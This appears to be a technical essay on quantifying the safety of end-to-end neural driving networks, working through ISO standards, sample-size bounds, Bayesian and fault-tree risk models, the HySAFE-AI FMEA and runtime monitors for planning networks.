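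The premises show that monolithic networks do not fit the method of ISO 26262, but not that they drive more dangerously than modular software. By 2020, Nvidia's network put out a planned path instead of a steering command. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, published that year, Nvidia's engineers wrote that they had avoided modules because, in their experience, hand-designed interfaces can fail to pass on crucial information. An interface that makes an error traceable may therefore also have caused it by leaving out information.

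### The dispute over sample size

Salay and colleagues also objected that end-to-end training can require exponentially more examples than a modular design. They took this objection from *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems.

The argument begins with testing. If a system may fail in at most a fraction ε of cases, engineers need on the order of 1/ε examples to confirm that it meets the limit, because with far fewer they would probably see no failure either way. For a fleet of cars that drives for years, ε has to be tiny. Now suppose that an accident requires several failures at once, for example that both the camera software and the radar software miss the same vehicle. Call these events z₁ to z_T. If each is at most c times as likely when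 the earlier ones have occurred as it is in general, then

P(all T failures) ≤ c^T · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

With three events, each with a probability of one in a million, and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, roughly 16 million labelled examples without an error would support this bound with 95% confidence, while direct testing of the whole system would take nearly 10¹⁸ examples. The calculation is correct, and the gap between the two numbers grows exponentially with the number of events.

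The result depends on c, though. Suppose wet snow covers both sensors and accounts for half of the radar's misses. The two then fail together in one case in 2 million instead of one in a trillion, so c is 500,000. Test data cannot easily rule this out. To confirm that the camera software almost never fails when the radar does, engineers would need about a million radar failures, which would take a trillion examples at one failure per million. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend their assumption by arguing that vehicles in a dangerous position are close and therefore easier to detect. This is reasonable for ordinary cars, but it is an empirical claim that somebody has to check case by case.

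Their bound for the full system also includes the probability that the car fails even though every module worked. They assume this probability is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. But the term also covers every hazard that the designers did not think of when they chose the modules. It includes functional insufficiencies of specification as well, which the modular design does not make easier to measure.

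The paper calls such a bound impossible for an end-to-end system, which is true of a network tested on its own. But if an independent emergency brake supervises the network, an accident again requires two failures, and the same multiplication applies, with the same doubts about c. The 2020 PilotNet report likewise predicts that combining the network with "diverse and redundant systems" will enhance safety.

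Later theory has examined training rather than testing, though for programs that generate a sequence step by step and not for driving. It compares learners that see every intermediate step with learners that see only the final answer. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), learners that see every step need no more examples for a long sequence than for a short one. Learners that see only the final answer need at most linearly more examples as the number of steps grows, and some problems require that many. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) limits the gap between them to a factor of roughly 40M/ε for M steps and an error rate ε. This limit grows linearly with M rather than exponentially, but at an error rate of one in a million it allows a factor of 40 million per step.

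End-to-end training can also need fewer examples than training on each step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which a single step takes many examples to learn, while the result of two steps takes none because it is always the same. A learner that needs only the final answer can ignore details that don't affect it, which is close to what Nvidia's engineers hoped for. But *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) points out that, under an unproved hardness assumption, finding the right network from final answers alone can be computationally infeasible even with enough examples. So the theory does not support a general claim that end-to-end training needs exponentially more data. It is much harder to avoid the need for about 1/ε test cases when the network is the only thing between the camera and the wheels.

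### Learned software in the standards

The standards did not adopt the Waterloo restriction by name. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to learned software and extends the concepts in Annex D.2 of ISO 21448. It covers any AI method and any vehicle function, so it applies to end-to-end networks.

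It treats architecture differently from Salay and colleagues. One annex covers the "identification of software units within NN-based systems", which presupposes that a neural network can contain such units. This annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. Another annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. The August 2024 draft from ISO also lists possible measures, including internal features that people can interpret and saliency maps, the family of techniques that includes Nvidia's bright regions.

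ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the underlying assumption that somebody has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets and assigned them to the AI component. A monolithic network leaves almost nothing to divide, so it has to meet nearly the entire vehicle-level target and needs the 1/ε test cases that go with it.

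The split between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that a system has separable parts. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 still covers a conventional pre-processing step, even within an AI system, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model. In Nvidia's design, ISO 26262 might cover the fixed rescaling of pixels, but it would not cover anything that determines where the car goes.

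Ratings for individual parts can mislead as well. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider a hands-off driving function that switches on when perception software wrongly judges the road to be suitable. Under ISO 26262, they assigned no integrity level because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they found that the same event could cause severe injuries and that the hazard needed further work. An end-to-end network has no individual parts to rate, so engineers cannot exempt one that seems harmless.

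Annex B of ISO/TS 5083:2025, a technical specification for the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800 is already due for revision. A third edition of ISO 26262 is also under way. Work on a new draft of the software part began on 21 October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. Comments on a working draft of Part 8, which includes the qualification of software components, closed on 3 March 2026, according to the Albanian standards body DPS. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL forecast that the new edition would tailor the software part to machine learning and appear no earlier than 2027. Until the new edition is published, the 2018 requirements for software units remain in place.

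### End-to-end driving in customers' cars

Carmakers are deploying end-to-end networks without waiting for the new edition. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reached customers widely in early 2024. In its release notes, Tesla stated that a single end-to-end neural network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets. Drivers must supervise the system, which makes them the second safeguard in the sample-size argument, but they are a poor safeguard when inattentive. Tesla's description also does not specify whether the network is monolithic or modular, which matters more to a hazard analyst than whether it is called end-to-end.

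## Keeping the network as one event in a risk model

An analyst who cannot divide a driving network into components can put the whole network into a risk model as a single event, "the car responds adequately", and estimate how often the car fails to do so. The rest of the model is conventional and covers how often a dangerous situation arises, in what weather, and whether the driver prevents a crash. An analyst can do this for any network, including those already in customers' cars, but the estimate has to come from tests of the whole system.

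### Hybrid causal logic

Hybrid causal logic suits such a model because it combines three kinds of diagram, and the analyst can choose how much detail to put into each. *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment*, a University of Maryland dissertation, links event sequence diagrams to fault trees in the usual way and adds Bayesian networks to extend the chain to causes that are harder to specify. In the dissertation, these causes are mainly human and organisational.

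A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The analyst can use a table to record that heavy rain makes a missed vehicle 20 times as likely, even if nobody can explain how, whereas the output of an AND or OR gate is fully determined by its inputs. Two events can also depend on the same weather variable, so the analyst need not treat them as independent.

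Thomas and Groth (2023), in *Toward a hybrid causal framework for autonomous vehicle safety analysis*, proposed using hybrid causal logic for self-driving cars. They argue from the literature that most current standards and methods were not designed for such vehicles, turn the shortcomings into a list of requirements, and check the method against that list. They develop the framework only conceptually, illustrate it with one simple perception scenario, and conclude that it could meet the requirements more completely than current methods. Their abstract does not mention end-to-end networks or software without modules, and their example concerns a perception system, which a monolithic network does not have as a separate part.

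*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) uses a perception example to compare a fault tree with a Bayesian network. It gives every probability, though the numbers do not come from a real car. Two sensors, each with its own software, look for the same object, and a fusion step combines their results. Sensor 1 does worse when the object is small or partly hidden, and sensor 2 does worse when traffic is dense, especially if the object is far away. If both sensors miss the object, the fusion step misses it 95% of the time. If only one sensor misses it, the fusion step misses it once in 10,000 times.

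In the fault tree, the four circumstances are independent. But dense traffic also hides objects, so Gansch and colleagues add an arrow from traffic density to occlusion in the Bayesian network, which means traffic affects both sensors. In light traffic, according to their tables, sensor 1 misses 1.4% of objects, sensor 2 misses 0.3%, and the fused system misses about 0.4 in 10,000. In dense traffic, the sensors miss 1.6% and 2.5%, and the fused system misses about 3.9 in 10,000, nearly ten times as many.

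To find out how dense traffic leads to more missed objects, the analysis sets traffic to "dense" for one sensor and "light" for the other, then swaps them. The direct effect on sensor 2 accounts for 82% of the increase and the effect of occlusion on sensor 1 for 2%. The rest arises only when both sensors get worse together. An engineer would therefore start with sensor 2's software. The fault tree is misleading here because in it sensor 2 can fail only in dense traffic. Removing dense traffic would then eliminate missed objects, whereas in the Bayesian network it makes them 3.6 times rarer.

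All of this depends on knowing each sensor's own miss rate. Suppose a single driving network takes in the data from both sensors and outputs a braking command. The tables for the two sensors and the fusion step, which have 19 rows in total, then merge into one table with 54 rows, one for every combination of size, distance, traffic and occlusion. The analyst has more probabilities to estimate, and each now requires tests of the whole car.

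### A stopped car ahead, drawn twice

*Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) includes a diagram of roughly the kind a monolithic network needs. It follows a driverless taxi on its way to a passenger. If something goes wrong, the car should carry out a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping safely. The diagram treats gathering information, deciding and acting as one event that either succeeds or fails. If it fails, a remote operator can still intervene, and if the operator fails too, the car may collide. The researchers merged the steps to keep the diagram simple and recommend splitting them for deeper analysis, but a monolithic network would not allow that.

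Now take a car with a driver that comes up behind a stopped vehicle in its lane. For a conventional stack, the event sequence diagram has four branch points: whether the detector reports the vehicle in time, whether the tracker keeps hold of it, whether the planner brakes hard enough, and, if any of these fails, whether the driver takes over in time. (A failure of detection here means a harmful run of misses, as in the braking example, not one missed frame.) All four depend on the scene s. Let d be the probability that detection fails, t that tracking fails after detection has worked, p that planning fails after both have worked, and h that the driver does not save the car. Then

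P(collision) = Σₛ P(s) · [dₛ + (1 − dₛ)tₛ + (1 − dₛ)(1 − tₛ)pₛ] · hₛ

For a monolithic network, the expression in square brackets becomes a single number q, the probability of an inadequate response:

P(collision) = Σₛ P(s) · qₛ · hₛ

The following numbers are invented.

| | Dry daylight | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 90% | 10% |
| Detection fails | 1 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 |
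| Tracking fails | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Planning fails | 2 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Inadequate response (q) | 4 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 |
| Driver does not save the car (h) | 10% | 30% |

Both formulas give 1.26 collisions in 10,000 encounters, 0.36 in dry daylight and 0.90 in rain, so collapsing the diagram does not make the total less accurate. The analyst can still see that 71% of the collisions happen in rain, and can recommend that the car not drive itself in heavy rain. Both formulas also account for rain affecting the driver as well as the software. Multiplying the average failure rates, 6.6 in 10,000 for the software and 12% for the driver, would miss this and give only 0.79 collisions, more than a third too few.

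Collisions are harder to diagnose with the monolithic network, because the analyst can identify the scene in which the car failed but not the step that failed. With the conventional stack, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 55% that a collision began with a failed detection, and the analyst can determine from the car's log whether a particular collision did.

The analyst also can't divide a target among teams. Suppose the manufacturer will accept at most one collision in 10,000 encounters. In the conventional car, halving the detection failures in rain would reduce collisions to 0.96 in 10,000, so the perception team can be given a target of at most 10 detection failures in 10,000 in rain and can test against it on a bench. The equivalent requirement for the monolithic network is at most 21 inadequate responses in 10,000 in rain. That is a good requirement for the network as a whole,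 but it doesn't show the developers what to change.

Collapsing the network into one event can lead an analyst to miss shared causes that reach outside it. Testers measure q on the whole network, so q already includes any overlap between causes inside it. An analyst who adds up separately measured parts can get that overlap wrong, so in this respect the collapsed diagram is safer. But a failure inside the network can also affect safeguards outside it. In a fault tree by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, an undetected perception failure can leave the remote operator with poor information about the car. The same failure could ruin the car's own fallback manoeuvre, which relies on perception data, and so defeat both safeguards. This shared cause is fairly easy to spot when perception has its own box. If the whole network is one box, the analyst has to remember that the operator's screen may depend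 on it.

Analysts can still experiment on the network's input, and they may need to, because a scene condition that correlates with failures may not cause them. In a smaller example, Gansch and colleagues consider a camera detector that misses fewer objects in bright light, but only because bright days tend to be dry. Brightening the images, as the correlation suggests, would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. Engineers could also test a brightness filter on a monolithic network, because the filter alters the image before the network receives it.

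### What 30,000 encounters can establish

To fill in the collapsed diagram, the analyst needs a value for q in each scene. If the network responds inadequately in a fraction p of encounters, the probability of n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of failure-free encounters needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p:

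n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000. If a car comes up behind a stopped vehicle once every 100 kilometres, 30,000 encounters require 3 million kilometres of driving. If one in ten of these encounters happens in heavy rain, checking a separate limit of 1 in 10,000 for rain requires 30 million kilometres. Every scene the analyst adds to make the model more informative needs its own encounters.

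The encounters also have to be independent and representative of those the network will meet on the road. For example, thirty thousand approaches to the same parked van at noon would provide very little evidence of how the network responds to trailers at dusk.

A good network can easily fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 encounters. With one failure, the standard calculation requires about 47,400 encounters in total. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* contains a much harsher result for classification software. Under one of its theorems, no finite run of correct classifications can restore a conservative assessor's 95% confidence after a single error. How much one failure should count therefore depends heavily on the assessor's prior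 assumptions, which the manufacturer and assessor should agree on before testing starts.

Measuring the rate of fatal accidents through test driving alone is impractical because it takes too many kilometres. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, cite an estimate that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to show an improvement on a motorway that has one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. They propose to supplement test driving with a calculation that covers infinitely many conditions at once. The calculation treats the network as a single function from image to steering, so the network doesn't have to be divided into modules.

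They trained four small steering networks in a driving simulator, two for each of two roads. One of each pair learned only from clear conditions and the other also from fog, night and low sun. At each of many points along the road, they took a clear picture and a disturbed one from exactly the same camera position, and defined every strength of disturbance in between as a blend:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_disturbed − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1

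Bound propagation then passes this whole range of images through the network's layers and gives a range that the steering output cannot leave. Ghalan and colleagues compare this range with the steering error the car can tolerate. Their simulated car travels at 32 km/h and has 67 centimetres to spare on either side of its lane. By their formula, a constant error of 0.84 degrees uses up that room in about 1.9 seconds, a steering counterpart to the 1.97 seconds in the braking example. For the car in the bend at 110 km/h, the same formula and lane would allow an error of only about 0.07 degrees over the same time.

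Without driving the car again, they identified conditions in which a network trained only on clear images failed. They also found a network that looked safe under the captured conditions but had its worst case at an intermediate strength that an ordinary test would have missed. They call the evidence for failures between test cases preliminary.

In the collapsed diagram, such a proof could justify setting q to zero for the camera positions and disturbances it covers, provided that the steering threshold is right. But the threshold includes a reaction time that the researchers fitted to simulated driving on one of the two roads. A blend of clear and foggy pictures also doesn't quite match thin fog, which hides distant markings more than near ones. The largest network had about 102,000 internal units, and larger networks require more computation. The researchers left out rain because the simulator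 renders it with a random element that a blend of two pictures cannot represent. So for the scene that causes most of the collisions in the invented example, the analyst would still have to estimate q by counting.

### Testing the parts instead

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, show how much knowing a system's structure can reduce the testing it needs. Their car drives at constant speed along a straight road on which stationary objects occasionally appear. In every frame, its perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the car brakes fully as soon as an estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold leaves a buffer, so the system gets several chances to trigger the brakes.

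A collision requires every estimate in the buffer to be too high. The probability of that cannot exceed the probability that any particular one of them is too high, however strongly the errors in successive frames are linked. Therefore

collisions per km ≤ (objects per km) × P(one given estimate is too high)

If the car encounters fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre and hits each with a probability below 0.001, it averages fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the result holds with at least 90% confidence.

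For a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres, both limits are set at 0.001 and the true values are assumed to be half that. About 15,900 perception samples and 26,500 kilometres of road on which someone counts objects then give each limit at least an 80% chance of being confirmed, again with 90% confidence overall. Demonstrating the same target by driving would take at least 2.3 million kilometres without a collision.

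A monolithic network has no distance estimate and no braking threshold, so the inequality no longer applies. But part of the saving remains, because the collision rate is still the number of objects per kilometre times the probability of hitting one. If road statistics show fewer than 0.001 objects per kilometre, engineers only need to show that the car hits fewer than one in 1,000. The formula for n gives about 3,000 failure-free approaches, which engineers can stage on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them on the road.

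That is far better than driving 2.3 million kilometres, but the engineers lose several advantages of the modular car. They can no longer test on recorded frames. If they later fit weaker brakes, they have to repeat the approaches with the monolithic network, whereas for the modular car they can work out a new threshold and reuse much of the perception data. The staged objects must also resemble those on the road, including unusual ones. Vaicenavicius and colleagues concede that their example is greatly simplified. It ignores, for instance, the danger of unnecessary braking. They suggest that there may be no alternative to "brute force testing" for rare combinations of conditions in black-box systems.

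### Dividing a failure budget among subsystems

Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, work in the opposite direction, from a target for the whole car to targets for its parts. They allow 100 FIT for collisions, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. ISO 26262 uses this figure for random hardware failures at integrity level B, and they apply it "notionally" to hardware and software together. Their fault tree has 29 basic events, from camera failure to cyberattack. After converting the tree into a Bayesian network, they find that perception contributes most to collision risk, at 46.06 FIT, followed by external causes such as weather at 18.93, decision-making at 18.85 and motion control at 16.16.

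The numbers do not support this conclusion. Dai and Kantarci assigned the failure rates to the basic events at random, subject to the total of 100 FIT. Eighteen of the events can cause a collision on their own, and each of the four subsystem figures is the sum of its events' rates. Eight of the eighteen belong to perception, so random assignment would give perception about 44 FIT on average. Dividing "misclassification" into three events would have made perception look even more dangerous.

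Converting the tree into a Bayesian network adds little, because the network keeps the tree's assumption of independence. Bad weather appears as a separate cause that leads directly to a collision, with no arrow to "failure to detect existing objects", although weather often matters because it hides objects. Gansch and colleagues, and Thomas and Groth, want Bayesian networks so that they can model this kind of link.

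The figures are more useful as a proposed budget. If one driving network replaces perception and decision-making, its budget is the sum of their two shares, 64.91 FIT, or one failure in about 15 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the network meets this budget would take about 46 million failure-free hours if driving were the only evidence. The model would not help a designer choose between more training data and a different architecture.

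The same limitation applies to models that compare the importance of subsystems. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a model with separate failure rates for perception and driving policy. An analyst can vary each rate to see which has more effect on accidents, and then decide where to collect data or change the design. If one network does both jobs, the analyst can vary only their combined failure rate.

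But dividing a budget does not reduce the amount of proof required. Dai and Kantarci allot 6.46 FIT to the failure to detect existing objects, and demonstrating that rate by driving would take about 460 million hours, ten times as long as for the merged network. Dividing the budget helps only if engineers can test the part more cheaply than the car, for example by running a detector on labelled recordings.

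## Opening the network by its blocks: HySAFE-AI

Developers can't work out what to change in a merged network from its failure budget alone, so an analyst has to look inside the network. Modern driving networks consist of blocks, such as an encoder that compresses camera images and a planner that outputs a path. In HySAFE-AI, which Pitale and colleagues at Nvidia proposed in 2025, each block gets its own rows in an FMEA and its own branches in a fault tree. HySAFE-AI also treats the training data as an element. Czarnecki and Kuwajima had called for a way to reason about end-to-end systems part by part, and HySAFE-AI is one candidate.

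Pitale and colleagues had objected that the ordinary methods can't handle a network's continuous internal states, its untraceable causes or its dependence on context. HySAFE-AI addresses the causes by dividing the network into blocks, and context by adding failure modes that unfold over time. It handles continuous states less well, because the analyst lists typical AI errors, such as hallucination, and treats each as an event that either happens or doesn't. A phantom pedestrian that appears in one frame therefore goes in the same row as one that lasts two seconds, although in the braking example the length of an error decided whether the car crashed.

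### A design assembled from published models

The method requires an architecture whose blocks are known, so Pitale and colleagues assembled one from two published models that generate driving video, GenAD and Wayve's GAIA-2. The result is a reference design for the analysis, not software from a deployed car. GAIA-2's main block alone has 8.4 billion parameters, about 34,000 times as many as Nvidia's 2016 steering network.

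The encoder turns camera images into a latent representation that people can't read, compressing them by a factor of 32 in space and 8 in time. If the factor of 32 applies to each side of the image, eight frames of 448 by 960 pixels become one grid of 14 by 30 cells.

A denoiser then predicts how the scene will develop by starting with a noisy latent representation and removing the noise step by step. In GenAD the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks a representation and then enlarges it again, with temporal attention layers that relate each moment to earlier ones. A decoder turns the denoised latents into video, while a small planner turns features from the encoder and the U-Net into a path of, for example, six waypoints. Another block feeds in text, such as a navigation command.

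The planner doesn't receive the video, so a decoder error could show an engineer a phantom pedestrian that has no effect on the steering, or leave out something that the car brakes for. This matters because the FMEA describes hallucinations as objects in "predicted images".

### How a phantom pedestrian gets 252 points

For each block, the analyst starts with a conventional FMEA guideword, such as "incorrect value" or "missing value". The analyst matches it to a general AI failure mode, such as hallucination, and then to what would happen on the road. Each row gets three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection, where a higher detection score means that the failure is harder to detect. Their product is the risk priority number:

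risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Pitale and colleagues scored eight example rows, first for the reference design and then with countermeasures.

| Element | What happens on the road | Severity × occurrence × detection | Score | Score with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, low-precision activations | Car reacts to an imaginary obstacle | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 | 63 |
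| Temporal attention | Car mispredicts others' motion in bad weather | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Training data, out of date | Car misses new road users such as e-scooters | 9 × 6 × 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Denoiser | Car reacts to an imaginary obstacle | 9 × 6 × 3 | 162 | 54 |
| U-Net, low-precision weights | Car misses road boundaries in unusual light | 10 × 5 × 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Planner | Car attempts an impossible manoeuvre | 10 × 5 × 3 | 150 | 50 |
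| Text input | Car misreads a command | 10 × 5 × 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Training data, corrupted | Car makes systematic errors | 10 × 4 × 2 | 80 | 40 |

The top row concerns quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that a large model fits on a car's computer. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. The rounding may lead the denoiser to generate an obstacle that isn't there, and the car may brake hard on an empty highway. Pitale and colleagues score the severity at 9 because an emergency manoeuvre can cause a severe accident, and detection at 4 because a phantom produced by rounding can look plausible. They score occurrence at 7 because inputs unlike the training data often cause trouble. That is a reason to expect hallucinations in general, but it doesn't show how often rounding causes them.

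The U-Net row applies to the car that drifts in the bend. With weights stored at low precision, the network may miss the road boundary in unusual light, such as low sun. This failure gets the highest severity, 10, but its total is 150, well below the 216 for out-of-date training data.

That ranking can help a team decide what to discuss first, but it doesn't measure risk. The scores are expert judgements on ordinal scales. A 10 is worse than a 9, but nobody has defined by how much, and multiplying the scores treats that gap as known. If the analysts had labelled the worst severity 20 instead of 10, the severities would have stayed in the same order, but the missed road boundary would have scored 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 and shared first place with the planner's impossible manoeuvres. If another expert rated detection for the top row one point lower, at 3, its score would fall from 252 to 189.

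Measurements could replace some of the guesses. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes experiments that insert perception errors and record their effect on collisions. Errors in recognising objects had an odds ratio for collision of 4.09, against 2.40 for errors in their position, and errors in timing had a smaller effect. Unlike a severity rating of 9, these figures can be used in a risk calculation. For example, if 1% of runs without inserted errors ended in a collision, an odds ratio of 4.09 would mean that about 4% of runs with recognition errors did.

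Occurrence scores need rates from driving or simulation. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes how Nvidia wants to collect such evidence. Under one of its sample requirements, camera errors that matter for a lane change may occur at most once per 10,000 hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without such an error. No one can tell whether an occurrence score of 7 would meet the requirement. Topan and colleagues call the traditional methods, which were built around deterministic software and deductive failure analysis, "necessary but no longer sufficient".

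### From one node to several paths

In an ordinary fault tree for the drift, the network is a single node: T = N OR S, where T is "the car leaves its lane", N is "the network steers too little" and S is a failure of the steering motor. HySAFE-AI adds the ways in which the blocks could produce N. Applied to the drift, it could give

T = E OR U OR P OR S

Here E means that the encoder loses the right-hand line, U that the U-Net loses it, and P that the planner turns good features into a path that is too wide. The analyst now has three places to look instead of one. (The sample FMEA has no row for the encoder, although every camera image passes through it. Pitale and colleagues say that their examples are not exhaustive.)

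If the block failures are rare and don't overlap, P(N) ≈ P(E) + P(U) + P(P). The analyst can use this formula, and learn more from the added branches, only if there is a way to tell which of the three failures happened. The U-Net's output is a latent representation, and no specification defines which values would count as losing the line.

Siemens has taken a more cautious approach to fault trees for learned software. Zeller's 2023 presentation *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* describes a small rover with ultrasonic sensors, a neural pedestrian detector and a program that fuses their results. The analysis divides the rover into components and treats perception as a single component. Zeller says safety assurance for AI is hard partly because it is difficult to divide a network into functional blocks that people can understand.

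One idea from the rover would improve the HySAFE-AI tree. Zeller combines a weakness of the software with the condition that triggers it and calls the combination a deficiency. The event U could become

U = Q AND L

where Q is "the rounded weights cannot represent a faint line" and L is "low sun". Engineers can change both the precision and the light and see what happens. Zeller had no method yet for giving deficiencies a probability, so this tree would still not yield a failure rate.

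### Whether the blocks are components

Salay and colleagues objected that the layers of Nvidia's 2016 network are only a structure for executing what was learned in training, and the same is true of most of these blocks. An engineer can find the temporal attention layers in the code, but nobody specified what they must compute about an oncoming truck.

Pitale and colleagues' best reply is that their method requires only what they call architectural transparency. They accept that the model remains a closed box in operation, but the analyst must be able to see enough of the architecture to identify the paths along which a failure could spread. This requirement is modest, but it does allow some conclusions. An analyst can tell from the connections alone that a failure confined to the decoder can't change the planned path, because the planner doesn't use the decoder's output. That conclusion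 still holds after retraining, which changes the parameters but not the connections.

Engineers can also check whether some blocks do their job. In GenAD the encoder and decoder are frozen, so training the rest of the model doesn't alter them. Together they should reproduce the original picture. An engineer can encode an image of the bend, decode it again and look for the right-hand line. If the line is missing, the encoder or the decoder lost it. Otherwise the encoder preserved it, and the engineer can move on to later blocks. Engineers can also read the planner's waypoints, but they have no such check for the blocks in between.

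The quantisation rows may be the strongest case for HySAFE-AI, because engineers can test them without understanding the network's internal numbers. They can run the full-precision and low-precision networks on the same images of the bend. If only the low-precision network plans a path out of the lane, rounding is a cause. They can then restore full precision one block at a time and see which change brings the path back into the lane. Pitale and colleagues recommend 8-bit numbers for critical blocks and 4-bit numbers for the others, and this experiment would help show which blocks are critical.

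Other rows of the FMEA table are harder to defend. The table lists the U-Net and the denoiser as separate elements, but in GenAD the U-Net does the denoising, so an analyst could count one failure twice. The table also lists limited training data as one cause of the denoiser's hallucinations, but this cause arises in the development process and could affect every block at once.

A related method avoids this difficulty by using the stages of the development process as its elements. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, from the self-driving truck company Torc, lists how each stage can go wrong. These stages are activities that a team carries out and can correct. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) reports that the method has developed from a concept into one based on practice. The two data rows of HySAFE-AI would fit this method at least as well as they fit a table of network blocks.

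### What a monitor can and cannot catch

HySAFE-AI ends with a revised design. A policy monitor estimates how reliable the network is at each moment by checking whether the input resembles the training data and how uncertain the network's output is. A safety evaluator applies fixed rules and physics to the planned path. An arbitrator selects the path with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks. Pitale and colleagues say this turns single-point failures, which can cause harm on their own, into dual-point or multi-point failures, which cause harm only in combination.

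The number of safeguards that could stop a failure depends on the path the network plans. A car that follows a curve of radius r at speed v accelerates sideways at v²/r. If its tyres can hold 8 m/s², the tightest curve it can follow at 110 km/h has a radius of about 117 metres. A right-angle turn with a radius of 20 metres would need 47 m/s² at that speed, so an evaluator would reject it however confident the network was. (The driver-assistance software openpilot also puts fixed limits on steering.) But the car that drifts in a bend plans a curve that is too wide, which takes less sideways acceleration than the correct one. That plan would pass a check of vehicle dynamics, so only the policy monitor could stop it.

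In the fault tree, the block failures now pass through an AND gate:

T = ((E OR U OR P) AND M) OR A OR S

M means that the checks pass the bad path, and A means that the arbitrator selects a path that failed the checks. The arbitrator is a new single point of failure, but it can be a small conventional program that engineers inspect with the usual methods.

The entire improvement in the FMEA comes from the detection score, which Pitale and colleagues lower to 1 in all eight rows. They leave severity and occurrence unchanged, so the top row falls from 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 to 9 × 7 × 1 = 63. They assigned these scores without measuring any monitor's performance, and some of the countermeasures don't justify a lower detection score. For example, training the U-Net to tolerate rounding should make missed road boundaries rarer, which would lower the occurrence score, but it wouldn't make the remaining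 ones easier to detect.

What the AND gate is worth depends on how often the network and the monitor fail together:

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the network has failed)

Suppose the network and its monitor each fail once in 100 cases. In 10,000 cases, the network plans a bad path 100 times, and the monitor would fail to recognise a bad path 100 times. If these failures are independent, they coincide about once, so the joint failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If instead 10 of the monitor's 100 failures coincide with the network's, the monitor's overall failure rate is still 1 in 100, but it misses a tenth of the bad paths, and the joint rate is 1 in 1,000. Both designs have a dual-point failure in the fault tree, but the second is ten times as dangerous.

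There is good reason to expect such overlap. When low sun makes a strip of tar look like the painted line, the encoder may output features that resemble those of an ordinary road with a clear line. A monitor that reads those features would detect nothing unusual, and the network's confidence might be high.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested several monitors on VAD, an end-to-end planning network. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human avoided. By this measure, VAD failed in 31.4% of 5,119 recorded frames. They measured how often each monitor gave a failed plan a higher risk score than a good one; guessing would score 50%.

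Monitors that checked for unusual internal features, one of the techniques intended for the policy monitor, achieved 50.0% and 52.6%. The test recordings came from the same dataset as the training recordings, so they may have contained few strange scenes, and the same technique reached 73% on a different network that produces lane maps. A monitor trained on examples of VAD's past failures achieved 90% using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the network's internal planning features brought no measurable gain, so looking inside the network didn't help predict its failures, though it might still help explain them.

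When that monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate fell from 31.4% among all frames to 17.1% among the rest. Nearly nine in ten of the rejected plans were failures. The monitor still missed about 43% of all failures, but most of these misses were unavoidable, because even a perfect monitor limited to rejecting 20% of frames would miss 36% of failures.

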